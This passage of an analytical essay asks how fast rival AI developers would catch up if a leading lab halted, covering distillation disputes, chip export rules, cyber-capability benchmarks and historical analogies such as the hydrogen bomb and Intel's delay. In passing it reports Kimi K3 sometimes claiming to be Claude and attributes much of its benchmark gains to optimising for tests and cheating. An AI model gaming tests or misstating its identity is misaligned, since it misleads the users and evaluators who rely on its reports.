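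Compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of people who could train such large models. Waiting made both easier to overcome. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million, while Meta's cost $1.7 million, less partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. OpenAI had not released its training software, but researchers at Nvidia worked out how to train models of this size efficiently and published their code, which Meta and others used. That help came from a third party and would have continued even if OpenAI had stopped.

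DeepMind and Google already had the chips and skills to build a model like GPT-3 but, according to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, had not realised how useful it would be. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there began building larger language models soon afterwards, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a range of one to 18. Cottier could not tell whether most of the speed-up came from the paper, inside knowledge or the excitement that grew later, when people began posting what they had made with GPT-3. Cottier also guesses that if OpenAI had not published its key papers, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later.

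If the six-month estimate is right, DeepMind would have needed thirteen months from May 2020 without OpenAI's example, instead of seven, so the example saved it a little under half the time. Across Cottier's range, the share saved runs from an eighth to almost three-quarters. Counting from late 2019, when DeepMind's own work began, lowers the central estimate to about 30%.

Yet OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by halting. If it had stopped all development the day it published the paper, DeepMind would still have known the approach worked and would probably still have had Gopher by December.

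### What DeepSeek took from o1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish instructions for reproducing the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

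DeepSeek already had much of what it needed when OpenAI released o1. Seven months earlier, it had published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes relatively little computation and favours the better of several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its own V3 model, using problems whose answers a computer could check. During this training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to 71% on a hard American mathematics contest without being given worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then used some worked examples and further training to make the final model, R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

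OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting OpenAI's models to reveal their hidden reasoning and training on it, as the researcher Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. In written testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. DeepSeek says that V3 learned from web pages, many of which contain text by OpenAI's models, and that the company did not deliberately distil those models.

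Even if OpenAI is right about the copying, R1-Zero is good evidence that DeepSeek could work out the method on its own once it knew one existed. Nobody seems to have estimated how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1.

### Staff and theft

People who change jobs take methods with them, along with a sense of which ideas failed. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021 and later overtook their old employer for a time. Some researchers have also moved from American companies to Chinese ones. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent.

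Epoch AI doubts that the movement of researchers between companies helps followers much more than leaders, because people move in both directions and the leaders can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A halt by the leader could help followers, since its researchers might leave for a company that had not stopped. Their knowledge would date from before the halt, but a follower needs nothing newer to reach the level where the leader stopped.

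There is little public evidence of theft. Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist, told Cottier he knew of only one example of hackers obtaining AI models or data, an exercise in which Microsoft's own testers stole a model by phishing. Arbel and Tokson report at least one breach of a major AI company in which the intruder took proprietary data. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about Google's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. None of these cases involved a hostile government copying a leading model's parameters, although a successful theft might well stay secret.

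Stolen parameters would also make distillation more effective. In its original technical form, distillation trains the student model to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Lambert explains that this is impossible through the leaders' paid services, which do not show these probabilities. A thief with the parameters could calculate them all, even after the leader had halted.

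### The dispute over distillation

Without access to a stronger model's probabilities, a follower has to rely on the text that model writes. The most useful text is the reasoning before an answer, which American companies mostly hide.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company published larger numbers in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

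| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then trained three generations of its Qwen models on the results. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.

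OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to extract results from American models for its next chatbot, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models, according to Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious that week, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026)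 reports that in September the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024.

Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains and credits them to changes in the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as lacking any evidence, in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

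Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its counts. But K3's behavior provides some separate evidence. thezvi collects user reports that K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, about one time in ten for one user, and that its reasoning resembles Claude's. It is less clear which Claude model K3 learned from. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, five weeks before K3 came out. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks this was too late for Fable to have had much effect, whereas thezvi suspects that most of the distillation was from Fable. Older Claude models could have been the source, since most of the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded went to Opus.

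### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. At the same ratio of tokens to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Yet Epoch AI notes that developers have distilled R1 into smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens.

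Distillation brought those smaller models closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. On the mathematics test MATH, R1 scored 97%, and a model with 7 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 93%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 72%, the 7-billion-parameter model 49%, and a model with 32 billion parameters 62%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a follower approach a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly the gap distillation would have to cover.

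Suppose a follower needs only a third as much compute to train a model. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, that saving equals nine and a half months of compute growth. If compute accounts for about half of AI progress, the saving equals almost five months of progress, which is a lot for a follower six or seven months behind. This is probably an overestimate, because the saving applies to training a model and not to the experiments before it, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

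Lambert gives distillation a smaller role. Developers use it mainly to get a model started on a new kind of task before a long course of reinforcement learning. The model then has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer needs its own chips. As reinforcement learning grows, copied answers account for less of the final result. The strongest model is not always the best teacher, and a badly matched teacher can make the student worse. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it would not massively hamper Chinese developers. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress that distillation campaigns should be prevented but do not fully explain China's progress.

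The researcher Gavin Leech, quoted by thezvi, gives the most specific estimate for K3. Leech guesses that distilling Claude accounts for 15% of the model's outsized benchmark gains, with only 3 points from imitating Claude's answers and 12 from using leading models to grade or select training data. Leech attributes 65% of the gains to optimising for tests, shallow generalisation and cheating. These are shares of K3's unusually good test results rather than its whole ability, so the 15% cannot be used in Gan's formula as the share that Moonshot borrows.

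Distillation would fade gradually after a halt. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A halted leader would release no new models to distill, but it would still sell its existing ones, and a follower could use the answers it had already collected to train its next release some months later. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to build its training systems and to research new model designs. A follower can keep using a leader's model for such work as long as the leader sells it.

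### What American companies borrow from China

Chinese developers also supply methods. GRPO spread widely after R1, and Nvidia and the American institute Ai2 have both used versions of it. DeepSeek devised a way to compress what a model has to remember about earlier text, which reduces the computing resources needed to process long documents. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. American companies also build on Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. These cases give the commerce ministry's counterclaim some support, but Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers.

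Some of what a follower seems to borrow from the leader comes from other sources. SemiAnalysis traces K3's new attention method, the way the model relates words to one another, through a series of earlier published designs. Much of that research came from universities, so K3 would have benefited from it even if OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped work years ago.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

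In autumn 2026, Chinese developers began to lose two American inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. Then, on November 19, an American rule began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reports that the threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who called the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term.

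Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. If it widens because Chinese developers can no longer distill the leaders' models, then they depend on those models and would probably slow down if the leaders halted. If it widens because they lose chips, that would be little evidence that a halt would slow them, since they could go on renting chips after American companies had stopped their research.

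The delays so far do not show which it is. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the release partly blamed the defences against distillation, and the chip rule came too late to explain much of the original delay. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, and a project that large might have run late anyway. The same person expected the chip rule to delay it further, possibly beyond the first quarter of 2027. Both restrictions have also hurt Moonshot. It began distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, and it reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

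Chips and distillation also affect each other. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more compute, since a developer pays an American company to generate text that the developer would otherwise have to generate on its own chips. A developer that loses its chips therefore needs distillation more, but has less capacity to train on the text it collects. Losing both could do more or less harm than the two separate losses added together.

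Comparing companies would help show how much progress is borrowed, because they do not all rely on the same inputs. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-east Asia, while DeepSeek trained at home on Nvidia chips bought before the export bans. Infobae and Exame do not list ByteDance among the companies accused of distillation.

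| Developer | Trains on rented chips abroad | Accused of distilling Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |

If DeepSeek fell further behind and ByteDance did not, the more likely cause would be the defences against distillation. If the reverse happened, the more likely cause would be chips. But four companies are a small sample, and DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips could also slow it.

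Another clue is which stage of training is affected. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects limits on distillation to show up sooner, in updates to existing models, because they affect post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. Limits on chips should mainly affect pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. Testers could therefore compare models before and after post-training. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November, is a useful case because it uses an existing pretrained model. If it improved on its predecessor by much less than earlier updates did, limits on chips would be an unlikely explanation.

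The timing of any slowdown may also help show how much of it is due to distillation. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, so distillation should account for more of any slowdown before that date than after it. But some suppliers have already pulled back. The Business Times cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries.

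A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. A developer could train two copies of the same pretrained model, one on Claude's answers and one on other data, and compare their performance. Repeating this for several models would provide part of what MTS Live asked for, the share of each foreign release that derives from American models. The experiment would not measure how much a follower gains from published methods, staff or knowing that something works.

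The share may also change as Chinese companies adapt. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback because Chinese data suppliers would meet the demand, though independent developers would be hurt most. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese AI less vulnerable later. The restrictions might therefore lengthen the American lead for now but leave China with less to lose if American companies later halted.

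## What happens when a leader stalls or holds back

The American AI companies have never all stopped at once, so nobody has seen how fast their followers would move without them. Four cases are partly comparable. In 1949 the United States debated whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the 2010s Intel, then the world's leading chipmaker, lost about three years trying to make a new manufacturing process work. OpenAI and Anthropic each finished a model well ahead of its rivals and withheld it from the public, OpenAI for seven months and Anthropic indefinitely.

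### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, officials in Washington secretly debated whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, unanimously advised against an all-out effort, though they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present added that humanity would be far better off if no one demonstrated that such a bomb could work.

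President Truman overruled them in January 1950. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he had good reason to doubt that Stalin would show similar restraint.

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later examined what the United States would have risked by taking the committee's advice. His book *The Advisors* (1976) tells the history of the debate, and his magazine article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) compares the real dates with two alternative histories. In both, the United States gives up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs and running small fusion experiments. The Soviet Union ignores the American restraint and, as it really did in August 1953, tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion. The United States then responds with a crash programme.

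| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

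The April 1956 date is based on the assumption that the postponed American programme would have taken as long as the real one. York thought it would probably have been faster, because computers had improved greatly since 1950 and the small fusion experiments would have supplied useful data.

In the worst alternative, the actual American lead of three years shrinks to two months at best, and the Soviet Union could get there first by about five months. York did not think those few months would matter. It usually takes several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It also had about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955, compared with the Soviet Union's 200.

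In the most probable alternative, the United States keeps a lead of roughly one to three years because the Soviet Union has no American test to learn from. Soviet physicists learned from the real test in November 1952 that a much better design than theirs existed, and York thought the test's fallout might have given them clues. The Soviet programme became a high priority around the start of 1950 and took almost six years. York estimated that it would have taken seven to nine years without the American test, so the test saved between a sixth and a third of the time.

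Historians question both countries' dates. York's American dates assume that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, or somebody else, would have found the decisive design idea soon after a late start. Teller and Ulam found it in early 1951, during the final calculations for an experiment that the United States had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without the crash programme, that experiment might not have happened, and the idea might not have come for some time. If a postponed programme had taken longer to find the idea, the Soviet Union could have been first by much more than five months.

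Historians still dispute how Soviet physicists reached the same idea, and the Soviet dates depend on the answer. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that fallout from the American test had revealed the idea. Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the fallout analysis. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's main designers, recalled that a chemist had absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

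By Soviet accounts, the idea came in the spring of 1954, and the test followed about twenty months later. The United States had also taken about twenty months, so the Soviet Union was three years behind because it found the idea three years later. York's estimate of a further one to three years is a guess about how much longer Soviet physicists would have kept looking without evidence that a solution existed.

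York also saw a chance, though much less than even, that a delay would have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, to agree on limits. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on regardless, and Sakharov's memoirs support this assumption. Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a weakness to exploit.

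### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but the numbers no longer measure any specific part of the chip. Intel's 10-nanometre process, for example, is about as dense as the 7-nanometre process of its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

In March 2017 Intel told investors that it was about three years ahead of its rivals. It expected their new 10-nanometre processes to be only about as dense as the 14-nanometre process it had been using since 2014. But Intel's own 10-nanometre chips, planned for 2016, had already slipped to 2017, and Intel later postponed them to 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, more than the usual doubling, before extreme ultraviolet lithography machines were ready, and too many of the chips had defects.

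The table compares each Intel process with the first TSMC process of roughly equal or greater density.

| Intel process | Intel's chips on sale | TSMC process | TSMC's chips on sale | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nanometres | April 2012 | 20 nanometres | September 2014 | Intel, by about two and a half years |
| 14 nanometres | Late 2014 | 10 nanometres | June 2017 | Intel, by about two and a half years |
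| 10 nanometres | Second half of 2019 | 7 nanometres | September 2018 | TSMC, by about a year |
| 7 nanometres, later renamed Intel 4 | December 2023 | 5 nanometres | Autumn 2020 | TSMC, by about three years |

TSMC matched Intel's 14-nanometre process in 2017 and passed it in September 2018 with chips for new iPhones. Intel had planned to reach the density of those chips a little over two years earlier, so TSMC trailed Intel's planned schedule by almost exactly its old lag. TSMC's pace had not changed when Intel stalled.

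In Gan's model, if the follower borrows nothing from the leader, the leader loses a month of its lead for each month it delays. Intel lost about three years, which was more than its lead of about two and a half years.

TSMC had little to borrow from Intel. It could take Intel's chips apart, as anyone could, but it bought its machines from the same suppliers as Intel and funded its research with money from its own customers. Even the new transistor shape that Intel introduced in 2012 had come from a university group in California, whose leader, Chenming Hu, had spent three years as TSMC's chief technologist.

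During the delay, Intel improved its 14-nanometre process twice, and said the third version's transistors were 26% faster than the first's. Its revenue rose from $55 billion in 2015 to $78 billion in 2020, so for several years the loss of its technical lead did little visible harm to the business. But Intel had tied its new processor designs to the 10-nanometre process, so they were delayed too. In July 2019, AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, began selling 7-nanometre chips made by TSMC.

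A leader that restarts can regain much of its lead if it still has more resources than the follower, but Intel no longer had more than TSMC. In 2021, Intel promised to return to first place by 2025. That year it spent about $19 billion on plants and equipment, while TSMC spent about $30 billion. Intel's newest process entered mass production in 2025, but outside estimates still put its transistor density below that of TSMC's.

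### The seven months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI trained it further to refuse harmful requests. The company also launched ChatGPT in November, using an older, weaker model. It shared GPT-4 with Microsoft, which began using it in Bing search in February but did not confirm this until March.

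Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters which choices about the release would do most to speed up a race with its rivals, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait. It said it had learned from recent releases that quiet publicity has a limited effect when people can try a new ability for themselves.

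ChatGPT did not run on OpenAI's best model, but it gave rivals a strong reason to hurry months before they could use GPT-4. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and in April 2023 the company merged its two main AI laboratories.

Anthropic had trained its first Claude chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released its own chatbot. Holding back a system does not keep the idea from spreading if another developer releases a similar one.

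OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, but releasing the model gave rivals access to its answers. By early April, researchers at Microsoft had collected answers to 52,000 instructions and used them to train a small version of Meta's LLaMA. The resulting model was far less capable than GPT-4.

Google was the first rival to claim it had matched GPT-4. In December 2023 it reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. However, Google had let Gemini work through each question many times. When both models answered in the same simple way, Gemini scored 83.7%. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it around the start of March 2024.

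GPT-4 stayed ahead of publicly released rivals for about a year and a half counting from the end of its training, which is more than 1.5 times its lead counting from its release. The gap between the labs was probably smaller, because Google and Anthropic had also finished their models some time before releasing them.

For part of that time, OpenAI was not rushing to build a successor. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company worked on making GPT-4 more useful and cheaper, and in November 2023 it released a version that cost a third as much for input and half as much for output.

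It is hard to tell whether the seven months of secrecy lengthened the lead. If rivals start working only when they see a product, each month of secrecy delays them by a month. If they are already working independently, secrecy doesn't delay them and shortens the time the leader has the best product on sale. OpenAI's rivals had started before GPT-4's release but sped up after ChatGPT's, so neither case fits them.

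### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's skill at exploiting software flaws as a main reason for the restriction.

Rivals had already heard about the model. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post calling it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Rivals could not use the model or train on its answers, but they knew who had made a large advance and in what field.

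Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, mostly of exploiting known flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

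A model seven months ahead of trend may be less than seven months ahead of a rival, because the trend follows the best models of the past year or so and the rival may be above it too, as OpenAI was. The figure also doesn't predict when others will catch up, because the trend can steepen. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated in February that the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that pace, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

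#### When OpenAI caught up

The first comparisons suggested that Anthropic's lead had lasted only weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model had completed it before Mythos. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

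But the institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In a later report, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing's members received completed it in six. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, several of the other tests were too easy to separate the two models, and newer, harder tests showed a clear gap in exploiting flaws.

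Schneier's point was about finding flaws, where Anthropic's lead was always less certain. After Glasswing began, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase probably came from spending, since the programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

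OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests of exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. GPT-5.6 came out by mid-July, so OpenAI took little more than three months at most to catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on the 32-step attack, ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer restricted model. Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months.

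OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6's strongest security abilities to vetted users, so the model's test scores can reflect abilities that the public could not use.

#### When open-weight models caught up

In June, no open-weight model came close to Mythos at exploiting security flaws, according to Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep. He told SC Media that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had, however, beaten Claude models at detecting one kind of flaw.

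Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the 32-step simulation soon after its release in July, as TechInformed reported in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It was much less reliable than the American models, but no model had completed the simulation before April. By the time Kimi K3 did, four closed models that anyone could use had also completed it.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back its parameters for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos depends on the test. The table combines Z.ai's own figures with results from later tests by Anthropic and the security company Irregular. Z.ai's figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and the later results come from The Straits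 Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | Score on CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Score on ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
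| Z.ai | Tasks completed in six hours on ExploitGym | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, in a similar test) |

On Anthropic's test, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within five months, since chance alone could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410 attempts. The near-tie on CyberGym is weaker evidence, because Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum. On the two harder tests that Z.ai ran, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, which is only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

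The overall estimates disagree too. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and finds a longer lag. If Barry counts from the model's release, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best models of January or February and had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

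Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and opened Fable 5 to the public the same day. Chinese developers could then learn from a new Claude model, even though the Mythos models stayed restricted. Anthropic later accused Z.ai of doing so without permission. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, so copying cannot explain all of its progress.

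### Holding back is not halting

The four leaders gave up different things.

| Case | What the leader gave up | What it went on doing | What rivals could learn meanwhile | When a rival drew level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, in York's alternatives | An urgent programme from 1950 to 1953 | Fission bombs and small fusion experiments | Very little, with no American test | About the same time at worst, probably one to three years later |
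| Intel | About three years of progress, against its will | Improving its older process | Little that they needed | 2018, about two years after Intel had planned to move ahead |
| GPT-4 | Seven months of public release | Safety work, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing | That chatbots were popular | About 16 to 19 months after training ended |
| Mythos Preview | General release | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | That the advance was possible, and some test scores | About three months for OpenAI, roughly five or more for open-weight models |

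Holding back a model stops rivals from training on its outputs, but this affects only rivals that would have done so. OpenAI could not use Mythos Preview, yet surpassed it on the same tests in about three months. A follower that relies heavily on distillation should lose more, but Mythos is a poor test of this because its developer released a similar model, Fable 5, two months later. A better test would be a model whose developer released nothing similar for a year.

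A leader that halts also loses the work it would have done in the meantime. If Anthropic had stopped all development on April 7, GPT-5.6 would have passed its best model on ExploitBench by July, and Anthropic would have had no newer model to compete with it. Because Anthropic only held its model back and kept developing, it had Mythos 5 ready before GPT-5.6 appeared. Intel had no successor ready, and it fell further behind with every product that TSMC improved in the meantime.

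The United States in York's scenario falls between the two. It stops one programme but continues related research, so York expects it to build a hydrogen bomb within 25 to 32 months of deciding to. A country that had also dismissed its weapons physicists would have restarted more slowly. An AI developer would be in the same position as York's United States if it stopped training larger models but kept its researchers and continued their smaller experiments.

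These cases are too few and too unusual to average. They are well documented because a great deal was at stake or because something went wrong. Few people would have written about a company that paused for a few months and stayed in first place, so famous cases probably make pauses look more dangerous than they are. The two AI cases come from a field with several close competitors, and the Soviet dates in York's alternatives are hypothetical.

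A single case can still disprove a general rule. Intel's case shows that a lead of more than two years can disappear even if the follower never speeds up, and Mythos Preview's shows that secrecy can fail to stop a close competitor from catching up within half a year. None of the four cases shows how long an AI lead would last if the leader stopped, because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working. The closest example of a halt is OpenAI's eleven-day pause in training in September 2026. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a rival would have gained less than half a point in that time, too little to measure.

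## Whether a follower gains by waiting

TSMC kept working while Intel stalled, and so did Chinese AI developers while American companies held models back. A follower can also choose to wait. When equipment improves quickly, a follower can finish a job sooner by starting it later.

### When starting later means finishing earlier

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when a team gains by waiting to buy a computer. The paper was half a joke, but the arithmetic is sound. They assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law, and that a team with a fixed budget buys one machine and uses it until the job is done.

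If a job would take N months on today's machines and the team waits s months before buying one, the job finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. Each month of delay shortens the computation by about a twenty-sixth, which is more than the month spent waiting only if the computation would take more than 26 months (18/ln 2). The team therefore finishes soonest by starting when the computation would take 26 months, or today if it would already take less.

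Suppose a job takes five years on today's machines. The best plan is to wait 1.8 years, buy a machine 2.3 times as fast and run it for 2.2 years. The team finishes after 4.0 years, a year before a rival that started immediately and kept its original machine.

The rival loses only because it never upgrades. The table adds two early starters that do.

| Plan | Finishes after | Machines bought |
|---|---|---|
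| Start now and keep the same machine | 5.0 years | One |
| Wait 1.8 years, then start | 4.0 years | One |
| Start now and replace the machine once, after 1.9 years | 3.2 years | Two |
| Start now and always use the newest machine | 2.6 years | Many |

A team that waits beats an early starter that is locked into old equipment, but not one that keeps working and upgrading. The team that upgrades spends more. A team with the money for two machines today could run both at once and finish in two and a half years, if the job divides evenly between them. Upgrading suits a team whose money arrives over time, as it does for an AI company.

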